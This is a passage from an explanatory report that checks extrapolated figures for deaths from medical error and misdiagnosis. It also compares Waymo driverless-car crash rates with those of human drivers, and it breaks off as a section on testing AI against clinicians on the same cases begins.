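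The third factor is less secure. The 58% describes all adverse events, most of them minor, and the calculation assumes that the fatal ones were preventable just as often. According to Makary and Daniel, Leape argued in 1993 that 78% of the deaths in the same New York cases were preventable, not 51%. Of the 180,000 deaths a year that the study implied for the whole country, about 92,000 would be preventable at 51% and about 140,000 at 78%.

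Researchers also disputed whether medical care had caused the deaths. McDonald, Weiner and Hui argued in 2000 that many of the patients would have died anyway. They estimated how many from the death rate among all the patients whose files had gone to a full review. Leape, in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, replied that this comparison was circular, because death was one of the warning signs that sent a file to review. If death had been the only sign, the comparison group's death rate would have been 100%.

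Leape was right about the circularity, but he conceded that nobody could calculate the excess deaths from the study's data. By his own reading of the deaths that involved negligence, an error had tipped the balance in someone already severely ill in 14% of them and had been a major factor in the other 86%. These figures were unpublished, and Leape knew how every case had ended. He acknowledged that hindsight could have inflated the reviewers' count, but he thought they were unlikely to have found adverse events that did not exist. But because the events were so rare, a few wrong verdicts would be enough to raise the total.

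### An average of four rates

Makary and Daniel averaged four rates of preventable death (0.71%, 0.62%, 1.13% and 0.38% of admissions) to get 0.71%. Multiplying that average by the 35,416,020 US hospital admissions in 2013 gives 251,454 deaths.

HealthGrades calculated the first rate from the billing codes of 37 million Medicare admissions. The other three came from trigger-tool reviews of far fewer files: the Inspector General's Medicare study, Landrigan and colleagues' study of ten North Carolina hospitals, and *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), which covered three large hospitals.

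| Study | Admissions | Deaths linked to adverse events | Share treated as preventable | National total from this study alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades | 37,000,000 | 263,864 | all | 251,454 |
| Inspector General | 838 | 12 | 44% | 219,579 |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 | 9, later corrected to 8 | all | 400,201 |
| Landrigan | 2,341 | 14 | 63% | 134,581 |

The highest total is three times the lowest. A simple average gives the study of 795 admissions as much weight as the study of 2,341.

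Some of the counts in Makary and Daniel's table differ from those in the original studies. *No, medical errors aren't 3rd top cause of US deaths*, a critique of the paper, points out that the table lists 389,576 deaths for HealthGrades, when the original says 263,864. The table also lists 14 preventable deaths for the North Carolina study, which judged only nine preventable, and nine for Classen's study, which has eight.

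The critique is right about all three counts, but two of the mistakes don't affect the total. The HealthGrades rate of 0.71% matches the correct count of 263,864, whereas 389,576 would have given 1.05%. For North Carolina, Makary and Daniel multiplied the 14 deaths by 63%, which gives about nine. (A press release from Stanford Children's had also attributed all 14 deaths at least partly to error.) Correcting the third mistake, in Classen's count, lowers the total by about 11,000.

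The wrong HealthGrades count, 389,576, misled Shojania and Dixon-Woods, who took it as a yearly figure and objected that it would be more than half of all deaths in US hospitals. Their objection fails because the correct count covers three years and comes to about 88,000 deaths a year among Medicare patients. HealthGrades' method does have other problems.

### Nine deaths become 400,000

Each death in the sample studied by Classen and colleagues represents about 44,500 national deaths (35,416,020 divided by 795). Correcting one entry from nine deaths to eight therefore lowers the national total from this study by about 44,500, slightly more than the Institute of Medicine's lower estimate.

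The study found nine deaths, but by chance it could easily have found six or thirteen in another 795 patients from the same hospitals. For a count of nine independent events, the standard 95% range is about 4.1 to 17.1. Multiplying both ends by 44,500 gives a national total of roughly 180,000 to 760,000. That range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that the three hospitals represent the country and that every judgment about the records was correct.

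Classen and colleagues did not judge preventability, partly because they believed that all adverse events may ultimately be preventable. Makary and Daniel counted all the deaths as preventable. Applying the 63% preventability rate used for North Carolina would reduce the national estimate based on Classen's study from 400,000 deaths to about 252,000.

A bigger problem is that Makary and Daniel's rate of preventable death, taken literally, implies that medical error caused every death in the sample. Their rate is 1.13%, and only 1.14% of the 795 patients, about nine people, died from any cause.

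That cannot be right, because the paper's separate death rates for patients with and without an adverse event imply that about six of the patients who died had suffered one and about three had not. Most likely, the eight or nine fatal *events* happened to about six *people*, some of whom had more than one. Six deaths would scale up to about 267,000, and using that number in the average would lower Makary and Daniel's total to about 218,000.

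### Whom the samples leave out

Shojania and Dixon-Woods object more generally to extrapolating from these samples, because Makary and Daniel applied death rates from mostly elderly Medicare patients to newborns. Being born is the most common reason for a hospital stay in the United States and accounts for about a tenth of all admissions.

Removing the newborns would lower the total by only about a tenth, to 226,000. The larger distortion probably comes from other patients who are less likely to die than those in the samples, including younger adults, psychiatric patients and people who stay less than a day. This objection is weaker for the Classen study, whose patients were 52 years old on average, with nearly a quarter in hospital for obstetric care. But all three of its hospitals were large referral centres, which tend to receive the most complicated cases.

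Patients' existing illnesses can also distort estimates of how many deaths adverse events cause. HealthGrades counted conditions that patients acquire in hospital, such as infections and pressure ulcers, and multiplied the counts by the share of deaths it attributed to each condition. But people who get these conditions are often sicker to begin with. Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite an analysis of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. Before infection, the patients who caught it already faced an 8.0% risk of death, compared with 1.8% for those who did not.

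If the infection were harmless, 80 of every 1,000 infected patients would still die, compared with 18 of every 1,000 others. Someone who compared the two groups without allowing for how ill they were would blame the infection for 62 deaths. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this difference, but only the part due to aspects of illness recorded in the data.

The same method can count a patient with two of these conditions twice. A later analysis for the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospital safety, removed this double counting and still estimated 206,021 deaths a year. That would be about 30% of all deaths in US hospitals, which Shojania and Dixon-Woods find implausible. They suspect that many of these patients had the conditions but died of something else.

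### Estimates that share their evidence

The Inspector General's figure of 180,000 deaths among Medicare patients is based on the same 12 deaths as the second row of the table. James (2013), in *A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms Associated with Hospital Care*, explains the calculation. Twelve deaths among 780 patients is 1.5%, which comes to 15,000 of the million Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, or 180,000 over a year.

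Makary and Daniel describe these as deaths "due to medical error", but they include every death to which an adverse event contributed, preventable or not. Reviewers considered 44% of the serious events preventable. At that rate, counting only preventable events would give about 79,000 deaths.

James's estimate starts with 38 deaths in 4,252 records from four trigger-tool studies, a rate of 0.89%. Applied to 34.4 million hospital stays, that rate gives about 307,000 deaths linked to adverse events. Multiplying by 69%, the average of the three available figures for preventability, gives about 210,000 preventable deaths. Classen and colleagues assumed one of those three figures, 100%, without assessing preventability.

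James then raised the estimate to more than 400,000 to allow for harm that trigger tools and incomplete records miss. Such harm exists, but nearly half of the higher figure comes from this allowance rather than from deaths that anyone found. He acknowledged that none of his four studies could support a national estimate on its own. He expected Medicare patients and large referral hospitals to have more deaths than average, and North Carolina to have fewer. Combining these samples gives a national average only if their differences happen to cancel out.

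Makary and Daniel cite James in support of their own figure. But each estimate draws on four studies, and three are the same, so the agreement between them is weak evidence for either. Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out that estimates based on mostly the same data would be expected to agree.

Panagioti, Khan and colleagues (2019) provide an independent check in *Prevalence, severity, and nature of preventable patient harm across medical care settings*. They pooled 70 studies from around the world and found that 6% of patients suffered preventable harm. About 12% of that harm was severe, causing lasting disability or death. Multiplying the two suggests that roughly 0.7% of patients suffered severe preventable harm. Makary and Daniel's rate for deaths alone is almost exactly the same, so both could be right only if almost all severe preventable harm was fatal.

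Ranking medical error as the third leading cause of death also counts some deaths twice. Official rankings give each death one underlying cause, such as heart disease or suicide, so a patient who dies after doctors mishandle a heart attack is already in the heart disease total. Shojania and Dixon-Woods note that the same approach could make diabetes the leading cause, since it contributes to many deaths from heart disease, stroke and kidney failure.

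### Starting from the deaths

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by sampling people who died instead of people who were admitted. The number of hospital deaths is well known, so they only need to estimate the share that better care would have prevented. The result can never exceed the number of people who died, and a sample of deaths contains far more preventable deaths than a sample of admissions of the same size.

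The Yale analysis, *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), pooled eight studies that had reviewed 12,503 deaths. Physicians had judged 3.1% of those deaths, or roughly 390, preventable. The three small studies Makary and Daniel used contained about 23 preventable deaths in total. Applying the 3.1% rate to the roughly 715,000 hospital deaths in the United States each year gives 22,165 preventable deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 2.2% to 4.1%, or about 16,000 to 29,000 deaths a year.

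The Yale researchers also estimated that 7,150 of these deaths were of patients who could have expected to live more than three months. This estimate is based on much less evidence. Only two studies reported such a rate, 0.5% and 1.0% of hospital deaths, and the published figure uses 1.0%. The lower rate, the same as Hayward and Hofer's for the veterans' hospitals, would give about 3,600 deaths.

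The Yale total is also an extrapolation. The pooled studies came from Canada and Europe, so the estimate assumes that a similar share of patients die preventably in American hospitals. If the American share were twice as high, the total would be about 44,000. The estimate of 25,000 by Shojania and Dixon-Woods has the same weakness, because it applies a British rate of 3.6% to around 700,000 American deaths. Neither figure has been corrected for noise in the reviewers' ratings, which tends to inflate rates this low.

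Even so, these are better estimates of preventable hospital deaths than Makary and Daniel's, because the reviewers judged, for thousands of people who had died, whether better care would have prevented the death. A national total of 251,454 would mean that more than a third of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable, about ten times the share the reviewers found.

### What patient files leave out

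The main argument for a higher figure is that reviewers can judge only what someone wrote down. Leape argues that any record review gives a lower limit, because staff conceal some errors and never notice others. Some harm also appears only after the patient goes home. The New York study found an additional 6% of hospital-caused adverse events after discharge but left them out of its rates.

Other methods do find more adverse events. The Institute of Medicine describes a study in which observers attended ward rounds and staff meetings for 1,047 patients and recorded every adverse event that staff discussed. They recorded at least one for 45.8% of patients. However, the study defined an adverse event as an inappropriate decision when a better one was available, whether or not it caused injury, so this rate is not comparable with the 3.7% in New York.

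A rate based on close observation can also be unsuitable for a national estimate. The Institute of Medicine cites another study, of 815 patients on a university hospital's general medical ward in 1979. Researchers interviewed staff as well as reading records, and believed that illness caused by medical care had contributed to the deaths of 2% of the patients. At that rate, 33.6 million admissions would result in 672,000 such deaths a year, nearly as many as occur in US hospitals from all causes. The rate may have been accurate for that ward, but its patients were much sicker than the average person admitted to hospital.

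Leape used a different approach to estimate deaths from one type of harm, surgical wound infections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 500,000 occur each year, and a controlled study found that they raised the risk of death by 4.3 percentage points. This implies about 20,000 deaths a year, nearly as many as the Yale analysis attributes to preventable problems of every kind. But Leape's figure includes infections that good care could not have prevented, so it can't simply replace the reviewers' estimate.

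Care outside hospitals is almost entirely missing. Leape noted in 2000 that more than half of surgical procedures already took place outside hospitals, where nobody had measured how often they caused harm. Nearly two decades later, only three of the 70 studies that Panagioti and colleagues pooled were of primary care. Medication errors are a partial exception, because death certificates record some of them as accidental poisonings. The Institute of Medicine reports 7,391 such deaths in 1993, including deaths from patients' own mistakes.

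Missed diagnoses are also absent from most medical records, and some are discovered only at autopsy. Leape cites studies that found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20% to 40% of autopsies. That range can't be applied to all deaths, because doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when they are unsure why someone died. Many of the misdiagnosed patients might also have died even with the right diagnosis.

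In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues attribute 8.4% of deaths to misdiagnosis, based on published studies of hospital autopsies. They estimate about 82,000 such hospital deaths a year, with a range of 51,000 to 128,000. That is more than twice Shojania's estimate of about 35,000.

Adding all 82,000 to the Yale total would give about 104,000 preventable deaths in hospital. That sum is generous, since some patients would be counted twice and others would have died anyway, but it is still less than half of Makary and Daniel's figure, which also covers only hospital patients. For their figure of 251,454 to be right, the reviewers behind the Yale total would have to have missed ten of every eleven preventable deaths.

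The true hospital toll could therefore be several times higher than the Yale estimate because of undercounting, but undercounting is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. There is too little evidence to say how many deaths from care outside hospitals are missing.

### Counting the harm from misdiagnosis

Newman-Toker and colleagues tried to cover care outside hospitals by starting with diseases instead of patient files. They estimate that misdiagnosis kills 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disables another 424,000. The first figure matches the "nearly 400,000" deaths that Pearl uses, and the total matches the "nearly 800,000" people harmed in Topol's argument.

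For each of 15 dangerous diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases by the share of patients who suffer serious harm because a doctor missed or delayed the diagnosis. For example, doctors initially miss 17.5% of the roughly 952,000 strokes that occur each year. As a result, about 94,000 people, or 9.8% of all stroke patients, die or become permanently disabled.

The 15 diseases account for 403,000 cases of serious harm. The other steps extend the estimate to every disease:

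1. Other vascular diseases, infections and cancers add 200,000. The researchers had no error rates for these, so they used the averages for the named diseases in each category.
2. Earlier clinical studies suggested that these three categories cause 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis. Dividing 603,000 by 0.758 gives 795,000.
3. About 46.7% of people seriously harmed by misdiagnosis die, according to earlier research. Applying that share to 795,000 gives 371,000 deaths.

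About half of the total therefore comes from diseases whose error rates nobody measured for the study. The harm rates for the named diseases are also partly indirect. The researchers took the general risk of serious harm after a diagnostic error from five studies, which contained 1,216 errors and 374 serious harms, and adjusted it for each disease using malpractice claims. Those claims show the severity of injuries only among people who sued, who may differ from other misdiagnosed patients.

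The number of cases is also uncertain. The main estimate counts a vascular disease or infection if it is the first or second diagnosis on a hospital's discharge record, so a patient admitted with pneumonia who also has sepsis can count as two cases. The researchers defend this because doctors could miss either disease, and they estimate that overcounting and undercounting roughly cancel out. Using only the first diagnosis lowers the total from 795,000 to 549,000 and the deaths from 371,000 to about 256,000. The lower total is below the paper's plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, so that range understates the uncertainty.

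Newman-Toker and colleagues made a separate estimate by adding up harm in hospitals, emergency departments and clinics, and got about 855,000. This estimate is only partly independent, although they present it as independent support, because the emergency department figures come from the same team's systematic review, which also supplied the error rates for stroke, sepsis and three other diseases. Its plausible range is also very wide, from 490,000 to 1,659,000.

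The estimate of 371,000 deaths is not directly comparable with the Yale total. By the disease-based method, only about 105,000 of those deaths involve misdiagnosis of hospital inpatients. Also, no one judged whether each patient would probably have lived with a prompt diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues write that it is uncertain how many of the deaths were preventable and how much longer the patients would have lived.

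The researchers do give reasons to think that many of the deaths are preventable. In stroke, for example, death or disability is roughly a fifth as common when the initial diagnosis is correct. Some of that difference could arise because strokes that are hard to recognise may also be harder to treat. The researchers suggest that halving diagnostic errors for the 15 diseases could prevent about 200,000 cases of serious harm a year, which assumes that harm would fall in proportion to errors.

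Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only missed and delayed diagnoses. For a comparison with AI, the most important omission is harm from false alarms, which includes unnecessary tests and treatment of conditions that would never have troubled the patient. An AI system that sent far more people for scans might miss fewer strokes and cancers but cause more of this harm, and a comparison against a baseline built only from missed diagnoses would show only the improvement.

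### Checking an extrapolated figure

These checks need only the original papers and a calculator:

1. Multiply the published factors together. If they do not reproduce the total, look for the missing step.
2. Find the number of deaths in the sample and divide the national population by the sample size. That shows how many deaths each one stands for.
3. Compare the claimed deaths with all deaths, first in the sample and then in the country.
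4. Find out whether reviewers judged that the adverse event caused the death and that better care would have prevented it. If not, look for where the estimate assumes it.
5. List the people in the national total who were not in the sample, such as newborns, and consider whether their risk is higher or lower.
6. If the estimate includes an allowance for unrecorded harm, ask what measurement it is based on.
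7. When two estimates agree, check whether they used the same studies.

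## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers by crash rates

Researchers can measure how dangerous human driving is by dividing the number of crashes by the number of miles people drove, then compare that rate with the same rate for driverless cars. This doesn't require anyone to judge whether a driver made a mistake. The best-known argument for driverless cars, however, starts from the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

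### What the 94% figure recorded

The figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally assigned each a single "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%. The reason was unknown in the rest.

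Suppose a man with worn tyres takes an icy bend too fast and skids into a tree. If investigators choose his speed as the critical reason, the crash counts toward the 94%, although better tyres or a gritted road might also have prevented it. The investigators inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed faults inside. NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

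Officials repeated the finding without the warning. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that the federal transport department and state agencies turned it into a claim that 94% of serious crashes happen "due to human error". NHTSA's website, which Visual Expert quotes, called this the "one critical and tragic fact" behind the promise of automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board that investigates US transport accidents, pressed NHTSA to remove the line, as she explains in Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). The driverless truck company Aurora still makes the argument, without the figure, in *Driverless, not ruleless* (2026), which calls road deaths "overwhelmingly the result of human error".

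Even if a driver's mistake had been necessary for all those crashes, a computer might make the same mistake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, re-examined the survey's case files. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) assumed that every car drove itself, had perfect sensors and never malfunctioned, but took the same risks as people do. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes that came only from failures of perception and the 10% that involved a drunk, ill or sleeping driver, about a third in all.

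According to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*, an industry consortium replied that driverless cars would prevent 72% of crashes if they also obeyed speed limits and traffic laws. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how companies will program the cars. Neither subtracts the new crashes that driverless cars would cause, whereas a measured crash rate includes them.

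### Building the human rate

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study from IIHS, compared people with the driverless taxis of Waymo, the largest American operator. The human side of their comparison is a simple division:

901,525 crash involvements / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Both crash rates depend on several decisions, beginning with whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, which publishes its own comparison, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A company reports every crash that involves one of its cars, so the human rate has to count every crashed car too. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the human baseline would make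 it more than 40% too low and make driverless cars look worse than they are.

Researchers also have to choose how severe a crash must be to count. Including minor crashes produces precise rates sooner because these crashes are common, but people often don't report them. Serious crashes matter more and are less likely to go unreported, but a small fleet has few of them. In the areas where Waymo operates, the company estimates the human rate per million miles at 3.77 for crashes with any injury, 1.61 for crashes that set off an airbag and 0.21 for crashes with a serious injury or death.

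The police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, or about most crashes that only damage property. NHTSA estimates the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%. To correct for it, researchers divide by the share that people do report:

corrected rate = reported rate / (1 − unreported share)

There were therefore about 147 injury crashes for every 100 in police files (100 / 0.68), not the 132 that adding 32% would give. Waymo corrects its injury baseline for this underreporting. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, so a national average may not fit all of them.

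Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by leaving the human count unchanged and removing driverless-car crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case where all three differed. They started with 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, some with a human supervisor, and judged 159 to be definitely or possibly reportable. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

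These judgements are subjective and the descriptions come from the companies, but only large errors would change the conclusion. The researchers counted 64 reportable Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged not reportable. Across all companies, the federal reports mentioned the police in 16% of the dismissed crashes. Adding back that share of Waymo's dismissed crashes would raise its count to about 113, which is still 44% below the human rate.

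### Matching roads, places, years and vehicles

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human rate. They used police records from the same urban areas and years, 2021 to 2024. They couldn't separate human mileage by vehicle type, so their baseline includes lorries and buses, while Waymo's own baseline includes only passenger vehicles. However, passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

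The mix of cities also affects the baseline slightly. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the baseline from 4.06 to about 3.84.

Differences within a city can be much larger. The IIHS baseline for San Francisco covers a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The human injury rate for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's baseline, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.87, so most of the fivefold difference probably comes from the choice of streets.

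Neither comparison accounts for time of day or speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either group, so slower streets could explain an unknown part of Waymo's advantage. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers', so Waymo may have done more of its driving at night, when crash rates tend to be higher.

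### What the newest comparisons found

| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
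| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two reportable crashes.

Waymo's figures run to June 2026. Its percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report, so the count of three could rise.

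The two injury results agree closely even though Waymo's human rate is two and a half times the one IIHS used. Waymo's rate for its own cars is also higher, because the company counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues usually dismissed a crash if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Each source is fairly consistent in how it counts injuries for human drivers and driverless cars, which matters more than the level of either rate. Combining Waymo's human rate with the IIHS driverless rate would give a reduction of 93%, and the reverse combination would give 55%.

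The two comparisons agree, but they aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's count of its own miles and the crash reports it files with NHTSA. Lin and colleagues note that an operator often holds the most complete data and has an interest in the result. But Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash, so outsiders can check the calculation.

Insurance claims can be used to compare crash rates without relying on police reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that the study found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars in the same areas. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have faced about 75 property claims and 25 injury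 claims.

Part of that difference might have come from Waymo's cars being newer, so the researchers also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. However, two injury claims is a very small number, and liability claims include only harm that someone asked the insurer to pay for, so they are closer to a measure of blamed harm than of total harm.

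All the human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so these results cannot show whether Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver for other tests, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Traps in the federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving cars with automated driving systems (ADS). In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed 2,450 of these incidents and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang identifies several ways the companies' reports can mislead.

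Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, including crashes far too minor for most drivers to call the police about. Driverless Waymo cars account for 372 of the crashes in the IIHS sample, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 would suggest that Waymo cars crash over 80% more often than people, but the filtered comparison puts their rate 68% lower. NHTSA has since raised the reporting threshold for property damage, so the raw counts could fall after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better.

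Towing is normally a sign of serious damage, but fleet operators also tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, for instance after a knock to a sensor. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

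Driverless crashes look milder partly because about half of them involve a car with nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 65.6% of the human ones and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had people in it, the injury share was 43.8% and the gap was 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This estimate is rough, since trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

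That 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to how often cars crash, so subtracting it from Waymo's 82% reduction isn't valid. Airbag deployments are a better check because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, which suggests that empty seats are not the main reason for Waymo's low injury rate.

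Driverless cars add traffic even when they are empty. If half of Waymo's miles carried nobody, its rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, only 37% below the human rate. The actual share of empty miles is unknown. With an injury rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. But a ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk may remove no driving, in which case every extra mile adds some risk. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that its service could increase crashes overall only by raising total mileage more than 80%.

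### Why deaths take so many miles

Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet could therefore drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than people. If deaths happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is

chance of no deaths = e^(−*rm*)

To exclude the human rate with 95% confidence, a driverless fleet has to travel so many miles without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. That happens at the distance where the human rate would produce about 3.0 expected deaths, 3.0 being roughly the natural logarithm of 20. Dividing 3.0 by the human rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 230 million miles. A death-free record of that length would exclude only rates of 1.3 or more, so the fleet's true rate could still be 1.2, which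 is barely safer than people.

Waymo would pass this test with its 271.3 million miles if nobody had died, but its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January 2025. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, that September, and the federal report on it, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo car slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist hit the car from behind, and another vehicle then struck the rider and fled.

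The Tempe crash should count even though Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, because the human rate also includes crashes in which someone else hit the driver. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Removing those crashes from Waymo's record but not from the human one would bias the comparison.

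The 1.3 figure is also a poor match for a fleet because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The IIHS data are a closer match, with 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a fleet would need to drive to statistically rule out each human rate, treating each fatal crash as one death.

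| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.3 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 365 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 484 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 596 million | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo falls well short of the first requirement and slightly short of the second. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles about 32% of the time at the lower rate and 6% at the higher one. A third fatal crash would weaken the evidence further.

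Zipper (2026), who is sceptical of such claims, quotes The Economist's conclusion that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives". The death count alone cannot support "almost certainly", and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, because whatever prevents 95% of serious crashes would probably prevent some deaths. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo ran these simulations itself, and simulated road users may not react as real ones would.

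Adding up miles also assumes that the risk stays the same. In the insurance paper, Jang points out that every software release can change it. Waymo's total combines many versions, so a fault in the latest one could go unnoticed among millions of miles driven by older, safer versions.

### One company's record

Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the evidence "increasingly shows advanced AVs reduce crashes and prevent serious injuries", CBS News reports. The crash rates behind such statements come almost entirely from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company because none had published enough mileage data, and they warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

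Cruise, a Waymo rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 reportable crashes without a driver, compared with Waymo's 64. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from those counts which company was safer. The researchers thought Cruise's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, against 16% for Waymo, but such a small difference could be due to chance.

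An analyst can also mistake Waymo's data for the whole industry's. Waymo enters "none" in the federal form's field for driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that keeping only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 leaves 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

Jang's comparison of crash types covers every company that files reports, because it doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. The ratio for human drivers is one to one, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Without Waymo, the driverless figure was 14 per 100,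 with a confidence interval from 0 to 45.

Those findings describe the mix of crashes, not their frequency. A company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix. Researchers would need mileage from the other operators to say that driverless cars in general crash less than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require operators to report that mileage by month and location.

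Even Waymo's results apply only to passenger cars on ordinary streets in a few American cities with little snow. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile there than the average driver, but a regulator cannot infer from them how safe Aurora's trucks are on a freeway or how well Waymo's own cars would handle a Boston winter.

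## Testing AI and clinicians on the same cases

Researchers can compare two groups of drivers by the mile when both drive on the same streets. Patients vary much more than streets do, so a hospital that treats sicker people can have worse results even if its doctors are excellent.

In a *paired design*, clinicians and an AI system work on the same cases, so neither gets easier patients. Both should see the same information. The correct answer has to come from an independent source, such as a biopsy or months of follow-up, and the people marking the answers should not know who gave them. Nobody has to decide whether a death was preventable, but the result is a share of correct answers, and turning that into a rate of harm takes several more steps.

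### Counting the disagreements

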